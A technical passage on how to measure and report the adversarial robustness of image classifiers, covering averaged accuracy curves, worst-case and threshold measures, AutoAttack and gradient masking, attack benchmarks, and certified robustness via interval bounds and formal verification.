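Doubling the number of intervals halves the maximum possible error. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point, the tester would need 48 intervals for A, whose accuracy falls by 95 points over the range of attack strengths, but only 19 for B, whose accuracy falls by 38 points.

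It often takes less computation to add points only where they help most. Each interval contributes its width times its drop in accuracy to the gap between the sums. For A, the interval between 2 and 4 contributes the most. Adding a point at 3 lowers the largest possible error from 0.113 to 0.088, whatever the accuracy there is. For B, the best place to add a point is 6, which lowers the largest possible error from 0.064 to 0.041. McCoppin and colleagues similarly recommend a finer interval wherever the plotted curve has an obvious bump.

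Scionis and colleagues adapted the points to each model when they reconstructed AutoAttack's curve. They used the usual budget and nine percentiles of the distances that their own attacks had found, which puts more points where accuracy falls quickly. This works for calculating the area under the curve, but a plain mean would barely distinguish between models if the percentiles are evenly spaced, because every model would have roughly the same accuracies at its own nine points.

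Real curves are usually smoother than the worst case. McCoppin and colleagues calculated their score for one CIFAR-10 network using several intervals between attack budgets, and found that it became stable once the interval was below 0.2 under ℓ2. They recommend 0.1 or less, which means at least five intervals up to the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A network whose accuracy collapses at much smaller budgets would need finer intervals, but each interval must be larger than the PGD attack's step size, which was 0.005 in this experiment.

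*Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem for rankings of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the success curves of two attacks cross near 100%, so a slightly larger budget can reverse their ranking. The paper's toolkit divides a stated range into equal parts, keeps each attack's best result in each part, and calculates the area under the resulting curve. The paper shows results for 5, 10 and 20 parts, and suggests starting with a few and adding more until the curve fits well.

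By default, Wu and colleagues fit a fifth-order polynomial through the results. Lower orders gave curves that went above 100% or below 0%. Even a polynomial that stays within those limits can bend the wrong way between two points, so the area under it may lie outside the upper and lower sums. Straight lines cannot have this problem, and they recommend them when there are five parts or fewer.

Tests of natural image changes have also moved towards finer scales. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses text-to-image models to produce pictures with gradually increasing changes and compares more than 40 classifiers on them. It argues for continuous severities on the grounds that people who rely on a classifier may need to know how it performs at different levels.

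### Tuning to known points

A developer who knows the sample points can optimize a model for them. With points at 4 and 8, an image that an attacker can break at 4.1 adds as much to the score as one that the attacker can't break below 7.9. The developer can raise the score by increasing minimal distances from just below 4 to just above it, and the score doesn't drop if other distances fall from 7.9 to 4.1.

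In the extreme case, the curve drops just after each sample point and then stays level until the next, so the true area almost equals the lower sum. If model A had such a curve, its trapezoid area would still be 0.319, but its true area would be about 0.206. As before, the trapezoid area overstates the true area by at most half the gap between the upper and lower sums. This limit does not apply to the plain mean, which is 0.490 for A and would overstate the true area by about 0.284.

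A tester can prevent this kind of overstatement by reporting the lower sum, which counts only the accuracy that the model must have had throughout each interval. By this measure, A scores 0.206 and B scores 0.541. However, the lower sum understates the score of a model with a smooth curve, especially when there are few sample points.

None of these limits applies beyond the last sample point. Model B has an accuracy of 42% at a budget of 8, but its accuracy could be zero at 8.1 without contradicting the measurements. A tester who suspects tuning should add at least one point above the official range, even if it does not count towards the score.

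A real network is unlikely to have a drop after every sample point, because training changes the distances of many images at once and by different amounts. A single bend is more plausible. Risse and colleagues' curves, for example, changed slope near the budget used in training.

Kang and colleagues publish their attack strengths so that other researchers can calculate the score. To keep the test meaningful, they advise developers not to train on its six attacks. This advice protects against a broader form of tuning, but only if developers follow it.

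### Who chooses the points

Model A's developer would prefer a range that ends at 2, and B's would prefer one that ends at 8. A buyer has no such interest and may know more about the likely attackers. IEEE's standard leaves severities to negotiation, so the outcome may depend on which party understands how the choice affects the score.

Fixing the sample points before testing keeps scores comparable and prevents anyone from choosing points after seeing the results. If the points are public, though, developers can tune their models to them.

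Drawing the sample points at random after developers submit their models makes it much harder to tune a model to those points, but it adds noise. Suppose a tester draws five budgets independently between 0 and 8 and takes the plain mean of the accuracies. If A's curve is straight between its measured points, the standard error from the draw alone is about 0.13, which is more than the largest possible error of the trapezoid rule on the five fixed points.

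A better method is to divide the range into five equal parts and draw one budget at random from each, which lowers the standard error for A to about 0.03. The tester should use the same budgets for every model, since otherwise one model could score higher only because its budgets happened to be smaller. The tester should publish the budgets afterwards so that others can repeat the calculation.

The main reason to draw sample points at random is to prevent tuning, because randomness by itself does not make the area much more accurate. Kunsch (2018), in *The Difficulty of Monte Carlo Approximation of Multivariate Monotone Functions*, summarises Novak's results on functions that only rise, which apply equally to curves that only fall. In the worst case, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n fixed points, and no faster if the tester draws all n points at random beforehand. If the tester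 draws points at random and also uses earlier results to decide where to draw next, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^1.5. Four times as many points would then cut the error to about an eighth instead of a quarter.

A minimum-norm attack removes most of the problem, because the tester can calculate the area directly from the distances the attack finds, without sampling. Developers then have no gaps between sample points to exploit, although someone must still choose the range and the weights.

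### Sampling error

The accuracies also depend on which images happen to be in the test set. If the true accuracy is 50%, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points either way. With 10,000 images, it is about 1 point.

Averaging over budgets removes little of this error, because the tester normally uses the same images at every budget. To find the margin of error for an averaged score, the tester can score each image by the share of sample points at which the model classifies it correctly. The margin is then 1.96 × s / √N, where s is the standard deviation of the image scores and N is the number of images.

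For model B on 1,000 images, the margins of error at the five budgets average 2.8 percentage points, and the margin for the five-point mean is 2.4. Testing each budget on a separate set of 1,000 images would reduce the margin for the mean to 1.3. Averaging helps model A somewhat more, reducing its margin from 1.8 points to 1.3, because A classifies most images correctly at some budgets and incorrectly at others, while B classifies 62% of images either correctly at all five budgets or incorrectly at all five.

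A's lead on the sample points 0, 1 and 2 is only 1.7 percentage points. If the tester used a separate sample of 1,000 images for each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.1 percentage points, so the lead could easily be luck. With 10,000 images per model, the margin would be about 1 percentage point. B's lead of 16 percentage points on all five budgets is too large to attribute to luck at either sample size.

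Testing both models on the same images is usually better. The tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each image and calculate the margin of error from these differences. This margin is normally smaller than it would be with different images for each model, because images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

Adding sample points does not reduce the sampling error from testing too few images. Once that error is larger than the possible error from the gaps between sample points, extra computing time is better used on more images or a stronger attack.

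### What to disclose

Wu and colleagues ask researchers to state the range they compare and the settings of each attack. An averaged score needs more than that, because readers should be able to recalculate it with other points or weights. A test report should include:

- the accuracy at every budget measured, including any that the tester left out of the score, or each image's minimal distance if a minimum-norm attack was used
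- the norm and scale of the budgets, the reason for the upper limit, and whether zero counts
- the weights or area rule, and whether the axis is linear or logarithmic
- the upper and lower sums, if the score is an area calculated from sample points
- who chose the points, when they did so, and whether the developers knew them
- the number of images, whether every budget and model had the same ones, and the margin of error
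- the attack settings, and whether they changed with the budget.

Changing the attack settings from one budget to the next could change the shape of the accuracy curve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* kept the number of attack steps or queries the same at every budget.

For models A and B, most of this fits in the table of five accuracies and a short note. The note would give the areas from 0 to 8/255 on a linear axis, which are 0.319 for A (possible range 0.206 to 0.431) and 0.605 for B (possible range 0.541 to 0.669). It would also include a warning that A has the higher trapezoid area if the range stops at 2/255.

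## Worst-case and threshold measures

Instead of averaging the accuracy curve, a tester can report its lowest point. Robust accuracy never rises with the perturbation budget, so this point is at the largest budget. If an attacker may make any change up to size E, the worst case over attack strengths is R(E), the robust accuracy at budget E.

### Everything depends on the largest budget

Over the range from 0 to 8/255, models A and B from the last section have worst-case accuracies of 0% and 42%, compared with trapezoid areas of 0.319 and 0.605. The worst case cannot exceed an average over the same range. The two are equal if the curve is flat, as with model C, which is 50% accurate at every strength up to 8/255. Model D, which is 100% accurate up to 4/255 and 0% accurate beyond it, also averages 50%, but its worst case is 0%.

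Reporting R(E) avoids arguments about spacing, weights and endpoints, but the comparison then depends on the choice of E. With linear interpolation between the measured points, A has the better worst case when E is below 1.25 and B when E is above it.

Carlini and colleagues ask developers to justify the bounds they set and attackers to respect them. If a developer claims that a classifier withstands ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger change does not refute the claim, even if the attack is useful to know about. A developer who sets E can therefore choose a modest claim that holds. A buyer should base E on what attackers can do, not on the size of the changes used in training.

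An attack can fail on an image at a budget of 8/255 even if it succeeded at 4/255. Any change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the tester should count the image as broken at both budgets.

### The worst case over attack methods

Suppose a model classifies all ten test inputs correctly without an attack. Attack G makes it misclassify inputs 1 to 4, and attack H makes it misclassify inputs 5 to 8. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so IEEE's average over attacks is also 60%. IEEE's worst-case formula counts only inputs 9 and 10, which the model classifies correctly under both attacks, so worst-case accuracy across attacks is 20%.

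Taking the lower of the two accuracies would not give this result, since both are 60%. The success rates alone are not enough to work it out either. If G and H had fooled the same four inputs, the worst case would have been 60%. In general, for K attacks with success rates s1 to sK on inputs that start out correct,

1 − (s1 + s2 + … + sK) ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ 1 − (largest success rate),

with zero as the lower limit if the sum is more than 1. A tester who publishes only one accuracy per attack leaves readers with this range, which can be very wide.

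Carlini and colleagues say that accuracy under the strongest attack is often very close to the input-by-input figure in practice, so G and H are an extreme case. They still want the input-by-input count because it also resolves a common confusion, where one defence does better against one attack and its rival does better against another. The count gives each defence a single figure for the whole list of attacks.

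With minimum-norm attacks, the same idea gives a curve of accuracy against budget. For each input, the tester records the size of the smallest change that any attack found, then sorts these sizes to build the curve. The combined curve is at or below each individual attack's curve at every budget.

### How AutoAttack counts

AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks behind RobustBench, measures the worst case for each input by counting an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because testers relied too heavily on PGD and often set it up badly (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020).

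Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD) with different loss functions. APGD adjusts its step size as it runs, starting at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. It does the same if the step size didn't change at the last checkpoint and the best point hasn't improved since. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

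Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under the attack was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 classifiers. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

It is still used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and runs it at several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 images per model. Each run gives the worst-case accuracy over four attack methods at one attack strength, so the runs together trace a worst-case curve.

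### Weak attacks raise the average

A weak attack finds larger changes than necessary, or none at all. For example, the five inputs with minimal distances of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 had an area under the curve of 0.45 up to a budget of 8. Suppose an attack always finds a change twice as large as it needs to be. The tester then records distances of 0, 2, 6, 12 and 24. Measured accuracy at a budget of 8 is 40%, although the true figure is 20%, and the area becomes

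(0 + 2 + 6 + 8 + 8) / (5 × 8) = 0.60.

Doubling the distances stretches the curve to twice its width, so accuracy rises at many attack strengths and falls at none. Using more sample points would not correct this error, because they would still lie on the wrong curve.

Seemingly small details of an attack, such as its loss function, can change measured accuracy by several percentage points. Croce and Hein ran the APGD attack on 43 classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, changing only the loss function and keeping the number of steps the same. Average accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and 48.53% with a loss they designed.

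### Gradient masking

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. A defence that relies on gradient masking makes the gradient zero or misleading but does not remove the input changes that cause errors. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, although an attacker using another method can still succeed.

Developers often mask gradients by accident. Rounding the input is one cause, because a tiny change then usually has no effect on the output. Adding random noise is another. According to Carlini and colleagues, adversarial training against a weak single-step attack can also mask gradients.

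Sometimes an attack fails just because the classifier's raw scores are very large. The classifier's confidence in the correct class can then be so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier for which almost every entry in the gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). When they divided all the raw scores by a constant, which leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

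Their own loss function avoids this problem. For an image whose correct class has the raw score z, it is

−(z − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying all the scores by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

Masking is especially harmful to an averaged score because it can make attacks fail at every budget. The measured curve is then high and nearly flat, and every sampled point overstates the classifier's robustness.

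Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks that can expose a failing attack. Two of them concern the curve and have already come up: accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and it should reach zero when there is no limit. An averaged score that stops at 8/255 does not cover the second of these, so the tester has to run it separately. The other checks compare attacks with one another:

- Attacks with many steps should beat single-step attacks, and doubling the number of steps should not produce more errors.
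- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, with very few exceptions on individual images.
- Random noise, tried at least 10,000 times per image, should succeed less often than a white-box attack.

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is the most direct test for gradient masking. A black-box attack has less information than a white-box one, so if it succeeds on images where the white-box attack failed, the gradients are probably masked. The tester can also craft adversarial examples on a similar, undefended model and try them on the defended one.

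Passing every check on Carlini and colleagues' list does not prove that an attack is strong. They call the list neither necessary nor sufficient, and put more weight on attacks designed for the particular defence. Croce and Hein found that even developers who had tried to follow the advice could overestimate their defences' robustness.

### How far single attacks fall short

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured how good the attacks themselves are. They collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six software libraries and from the original developers. They ran these on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, with a limit of 2,000 queries per image. Each forward pass through the network, which gives its output, and each backward pass, which gives the gradient, counted as one query. They kept the smallest successful change that each attack found for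 each image, then combined all the attacks, image by image, into a best curve for each model.

They grade each attack by how close its curve comes to the combined one. Let E* be the smallest budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. The optimality score is

(R(0) × E* − area for this attack) / (R(0) × E* − area for the combined curve),

with both areas measured from 0 to E*. An attack that never succeeds within E* scores 0, and one that always finds the smallest known change scores 1.

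For example, in the first section's table of five inputs, attack A found distances of 0, 3, 5, 10 and 12, and attack B found 0, 6, 3, 7 and 14. The smallest distances for each input are 0, 3, 3, 7 and 12, so E* is 12. The areas up to 12 are 6.0 for attack A, 5.6 for attack B and 5.0 for the combination. Accuracy without an attack is 80%, so R(0) × E* is 9.6. Attack A scores (9.6 − 6.0) / (9.6 − 5.0), or 78%, and attack B scores (9.6 − 5.6) / (9.6 − 5.0), or 87%. Despite attack A's score of 78%, a tester who used only that attack would overstate the area by a fifth.

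No attack averaged 100% across the models. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 97.6% under ℓ∞, 92.9% under ℓ2, 93.2% under ℓ1 and 98.4% under ℓ0, which counts how many values the attacker changes. On ImageNet, the best scores were all at least 98%. A single well-chosen attack can therefore come close to the combination, especially under ℓ0.

A carelessly chosen attack can perform very poorly. The single-step fast gradient sign method scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. One library's version of PGD scored 55.6% under ℓ1, although it eventually found an adversarial example for every image. It therefore passes the check for success without a limit on perturbation size, but its perturbations are much larger than necessary.

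The same attack can also perform very differently in different software. APGD scored 90.9% under ℓ1 in its original code but only about 26% in another library, whose version made five random starts instead of one and ran out of queries before trying smaller budgets. But on ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1%, while a different library's version, which used another loss function, scored 97%.

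A test report that says only "APGD" therefore omits important information. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a shorter account of the same benchmark, warns against using ready-made attacks without validating them, particularly where safety or regulation is involved.

Better attacks usually take longer, though not always. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the fast gradient sign method took 8 seconds in the benchmark and the best attack took 626. On ImageNet under ℓ1, APGD scored 98.0% in 1,086 seconds, while PDPGD scored 97.3% in 339. For most purposes, an extra 0.7 points is probably not worth three times the computing time.

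All these scores are relative to the best of the attacks that Cinà and colleagues tried. If a stronger attack exists, the true curve is lower than their combined one, and each attack is further from the true curve than its score suggests.

### Combining attacks within a query limit

To avoid running 102 attacks on every new classifier, Scionis and colleagues looked for small combinations that do almost as well. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks and added random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries per image, and they recorded the smallest change found after every ten queries.

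They built each combination in steps, each time giving more queries to the attack that would most improve the average optimality score per extra query. They saved the result at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They used 17 of their 30 defences to choose the combinations and kept the other 13 for testing. Average optimality on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the combinations were not overfitted to the first 17.

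The table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test defences. The second column covers the whole curve, and the last two cover accuracy at the usual budget, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Norm | Optimality equal or better | Accuracy equal or lower | Mean difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
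| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack is still slightly ahead under ℓ∞ at the budget testers normally use. Under ℓ2 it can leave a larger gap. One ImageNet defence was 20.3% accurate under AutoAttack and 15.5% accurate under the combination, so AutoAttack overstated its robustness by at least 4.8 points.

The results for the whole curve may slightly understate AutoAttack's strength, because Scionis and colleagues drew its curve with straight lines between ten points. Where the true curve flattens out as it falls, the straight lines run above it and overstate the model's accuracy. This does not affect the comparison at the usual budget.

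The number of queries AutoAttack needs depends on how robust the classifier is. At the usual ℓ∞ budget, the test defences required from 192 queries per image, for one that lost all its accuracy, to 6,691, for one that kept 67.8%. These counts are for a single budget, while the combination produces a complete curve with 12,000 queries.

A tester can also stop early. Suppose a new classifier's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established classifier's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new curve, so Scionis and colleagues would reject the new classifier at that point. This is sensible, but the established classifier's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it too.

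When Scionis and colleagues ranked defences by area, the order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries for six of their eight pairings of norm and data set. Once the attacks are reasonably strong, the area seems more reliable for comparing classifiers than for measuring how robust any one of them is.

The combinations contain only gradient-based attacks, so they cannot properly test defences that mask gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly to cover such cases. A tester with enough computing time should run both and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

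### The largest budget that meets a requirement

A fixed-budget test starts with the attack strength and measures the accuracy. A threshold measure starts with the accuracy that the user needs and finds the attack strength. For a required accuracy t, let

D(t) = the budget up to which R(ε) stays at or above t.

Finding D(t) with a minimum-norm attack only requires sorting the distances. If there are 1,000 images and the required accuracy is 60%, D(t) is the 600th largest distance. If the required accuracy is 50%, D(t) is the median distance, a common summary of minimum-norm attack results. Carlini and colleagues consider the mean or median distance the most useful single number when the attack has no size limit. The mean is an average measure because it equals the area under the whole curve, and the median is a threshold measure.

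A threshold measure adds nothing when the tester only needs a pass mark. For example, a classifier has at least 60% accuracy at 4/255 exactly when its budget for 60% accuracy is at least 4/255. The measure makes a difference when the tester ranks classifiers, because the ranking then depends on the required accuracy instead of a maximum budget, and a buyer may know the required accuracy better. McCoppin and colleagues give the example of sorting mail by machine, where an error rate above 5% might cost a business more than it saves in labour.

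ROBY, an earlier tool, divides D(t) by the size of the largest plausible change. The result is the share of the plausible range in which the classifier is good enough. Unlike D(t), ROBY requires choosing a maximum, and scores are comparable only if everyone chooses the same one.

D(t) gives no credit for accuracy above the requirement. If the requirement is 60%, a classifier that stays at 99% until strength 4 and one that stays at 61% until strength 4 get the same result. McCoppin and colleagues' area measure, which they call Expected Viable Performance (EVP), does separate them:

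EVP(t) = area under R(ε) from ε = 0 to ε = D(t).

The two classifiers then score 3.96 and 2.44.

McCoppin and colleagues prefer to base t on the costs and benefits of the application. For testers who cannot, they offer a default based on the number of classes, C:

t = 1/C + 0.5 × √((1/C) × (1 − 1/C)).

The formula gives 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for 1,000. It ensures that the classifier is clearly better than guessing, but that is a low standard. A digit classifier that is wrong three times out of four would still count as viable.

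The next table applies both measures to models A and B, with straight lines between their measured points and budgets in units of 1/255.

| Required accuracy | D(t) for A | D(t) for B | EVP for A | EVP for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | None | 0.31 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.80 | 4.00 | 1.44 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 6.22 | 1.68 | 4.02 |

B never reaches 90%, even without an attack, so it has no budget in the first row. The curves cross at an accuracy of about 74%, so A has the larger D(t) for any stricter requirement and B for any looser one. The ranking by EVP changes at about 73%. Under either measure, which model is better depends on how many errors are acceptable, which a buyer can discuss.

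Models C and D are a harder test. Suppose that C's accuracy drops to zero beyond strength 8. If the required accuracy is 60%, C fails at every strength and D holds out to strength 4, so D scores higher on both measures. If the requirement is 50%, C holds out to strength 8 and D only to strength 4, but both have an EVP of 4. EVP, like the plain area, therefore fails to separate them. The measure D(t) does separate them, but it doesn't reflect that C makes far more errors than D at low strengths.

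A threshold can also make the score change abruptly. If the requirement is 50% and C gets one more image wrong out of 1,000, its accuracy is 49.9% and its EVP falls from 4 to 0. McCoppin and colleagues mention "soft" thresholds as future work. Until someone develops them, a tester can report results for several requirements, as in the table.

Sampling error affects D(t) more when the curve is nearly flat. With 1,000 images, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Around that level, A loses 20 points per unit of budget, so its D(t) of 2.25 has a margin of error of about 0.15. B loses 4.5 points per unit, so its D(t) of 6.22 has a margin of error of about 0.7.

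A weak attack inflates threshold measures too. If an attack finds changes twice as large as necessary, D(t) doubles. McCoppin and colleagues note that EVP also needs many more accuracy measurements than a test at one budget.

### Objections to worst-case figures

Critics can say that a worst-case figure is too pessimistic. It assumes that the attacker knows the classifier, tries every method on the list and uses the whole budget each time. Many real attackers will do none of this. Carlini and colleagues accept that users may be unwilling to give up any ordinary accuracy for protection if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm.

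A security test under typical conditions can miss the danger. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly. They also see little reason to assume that an attacker can run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000.

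Figures described as "worst-case" are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the true worst case may be lower. The test images are also an ordinary sample, while a real attacker might look for the ones that are easiest to attack. If an unrealistically large attack budget makes a figure too pessimistic, the tester can lower the budget.

The count can be too harsh on classifiers that make random choices. Suppose a classifier gets an image right 90% of the time, whatever the attacker does. The chance that it is right in all ten of ten independent attacks is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. IEEE's formula would therefore count the image as broken in most tests, although none of the attacks had any effect. The 35% figure is fair if real attackers get ten attempts and need one success, but much too low if they get only one attempt.

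Another objection to worst-case accuracy is that it depends on which attacks the tester runs. A tester who runs two attacks will usually report a higher figure than one who runs twenty, so the two figures are not comparable. An average over attacks also depends on the list, and unlike worst-case accuracy, it can rise when a tester adds weak attacks.

A fixed list of attacks such as AutoAttack makes results comparable, but developers can tune their defences to it. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the attack used in training is likely to overestimate robustness, even if that attack is the strongest known. The best compromise is to run the fixed list for comparison, add attacks designed for the defence being tested, and report both results. Only a mathematical guarantee can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

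Worst-case figures also lose detail, because many classifiers have zero accuracy at a large budget and the tester cannot tell them apart. Three of Scionis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defences had 0.0% accuracy at 8/255 under ℓ∞, but the areas under their curves were 1.3%, 10.3% and 13.5% of the area under the defence frontier. These differences are of no use against an attacker who can use the full 8/255, but they may matter against weaker attackers or to a researcher who wants to know whether a new method helps at all.

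A single worst-case figure does not show which attack caused the errors. If one attack causes nearly all of them, a developer may be able to fix a specific weakness. Publishing the results for each image, attack and budget would keep this information. Readers could then work out the worst case, an average or a threshold budget, and see which images were misclassified under only one attack.

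## Certified measures

A certificate for an input guarantees that no change up to a stated size, measured in a stated norm, alters the classifier's answer. It covers every attack within that limit, including ones not yet invented. The certified radius is the largest size of change that the guarantee covers. Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least ε. Some methods give a mathematical proof, while others give a guarantee at a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

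Let c(x) be the certified radius of input x, or zero if the classifier gets x wrong. Then

c(x) ≤ ρ(x) ≤ d(x),

where, as before, ρ(x) is the minimal distance and d(x) is the smallest successful change that an attack has found. The true accuracy curve therefore lies between the certified curve and the curve measured by attack, and the areas under the three curves come in the same order.

At a given attack budget, each test input is proven robust, broken by an attack, or undecided. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs proven robust, and accuracy under attack also includes the undecided ones. The gap between the two curves is therefore the share of undecided inputs. A stronger attack might break some of these, and a better proof method might prove others robust. When the gap is narrow, the tester knows the robust accuracy almost exactly, even if that accuracy is poor, but a wide gap may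 only mean that the proofs are weak.

### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Formal verification treats a network as a formula and proves statements about it. One simple method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for the values each artificial neuron can take while the input varies within the budget. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of a network with the output 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), where ReLU is a common operation that turns negative numbers into zero. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, and ReLU turns this into a range from 0 to 2. The output therefore lies between 0 and 2, so it can never be negative.

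A slightly larger invented network shows where the method loses accuracy. It has two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and outputs "cat" if the margin h1 − h2 is positive. For the input x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.3, h1 is 0.8 and h2 is 0.2, so the margin is 0.6. The table shows the intervals at each step through the network for two ℓ∞ budgets.

| Quantity | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
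| x1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| h1 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| h2 | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| Margin h1 − h2 | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.2 |

At a budget of 0.1 the margin stays positive, which proves that the answer is always "cat". At 0.2 the lower limit is negative, so the method cannot certify the answer. Yet the answer is safe at 0.2, because the network outputs "cat" until x2 falls to zero, which takes a change of 0.3. The interval method bounds each neuron separately, without accounting for their shared inputs. The lowest h1 requires x1 to be 0.3 and the highest h2 requires it to be 0.7, which cannot both hold for the same input. Interval bounds certify a radius of only 0.15 for this input, half its minimal distance.

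The looseness gets worse in deeper networks. Mao and colleagues cite earlier findings that it grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### What complete solvers add

A complete solver gives the exact answer if it has enough time. It can do this by splitting the problem into cases in which every ReLU is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). Within each case the network is a linear formula, so the solver can find its lowest value exactly.

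In the example with a budget of 0.2, h1 is always on, so only h2 needs splitting. If h2 is on, the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which is at least 0.2. If h2 is off, x1 is no larger than x2, and the margin is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6. The solver therefore proves that the margin is positive in both cases, which the intervals could not do.

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can give more than a billion. Modern verifiers use fast approximate bounds to dismiss most cases and split only where they have to. Even so, Mao and colleagues report that the computation grows exponentially with network size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) puts the limit for exact methods at about 100,000 neuron outputs. Even that size is feasible only for networks whose training has made them easier to verify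 but less flexible.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

*Methodology for the use of formal methods* (ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023), the second part of the ISO/IEC series on neural networks, covers such proofs. It was published as a finished standard in August 2023, while Part 3 is still a draft. In its procedure, the developer models the system mathematically, states a requirement and applies a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer, corresponding to proven, broken and undecided inputs.

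To prove that a network still performs well when its inputs are noisy, a developer must state a stability property, which is the extent to which the output stays the same as the input varies. The developer can check whether the variation stays under a threshold or find the largest region in which the output is stable. For a single image, finding that region is similar to finding the image's minimal distance. The criterion for judging stability must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. A developer may use the criterion to compare networks only if they perform the same task and the criterion covers the same inputs and proves the same objective, so two certified accuracies at different budgets would not be comparable.

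These stability rules set no norm or budget and do not average over budgets. Like ETSI, ISO/IEC distinguishes local from global robustness. Certified accuracy counts local guarantees, which do not extend to other samples. Global properties are harder to state for images than for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own from which a developer could work out which values are valid.

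### Certified and attacked accuracy side by side

In a 2025 conference benchmark, Mao and colleagues compared certified and attacked accuracy on the same data and budgets. They trained networks of the same design with several methods. In the table, "interval training" means training a network to keep its interval bounds tight so that proofs succeed more often. MTL-IBP combines interval training with adversarial training. All figures are for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞.

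| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | About 0% | 72.41% |
| 2/255 | Interval | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.71% | About 0% | 35.93% |
| 8/255 | Interval | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

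Each row is a separate network trained for its own budget, so the results at the two budgets don't form a single curve. With MTL-IBP at 2/255, the tester proved 64.41% of the images safe and left 3.28% undecided, so robust accuracy is between 64.41% and 67.69%. Interval training at the same budget leaves a gap of only 0.11 points between the bounds, but its robust accuracy is lower.

The adversarially trained networks have an enormous gap, but the evidence for "about 0%" is limited. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and certified none of the first ten. If those ten are like a random sample, the certifiable share could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A timeout also leaves open whether an image is safe. AutoAttack, which produced the attacked figures for these networks, came within a fraction of a point on average of Scionis and colleagues' more thorough search under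 ℓ∞. The true accuracy is probably much closer to 72% than to zero, although no proof rules out a better attack.

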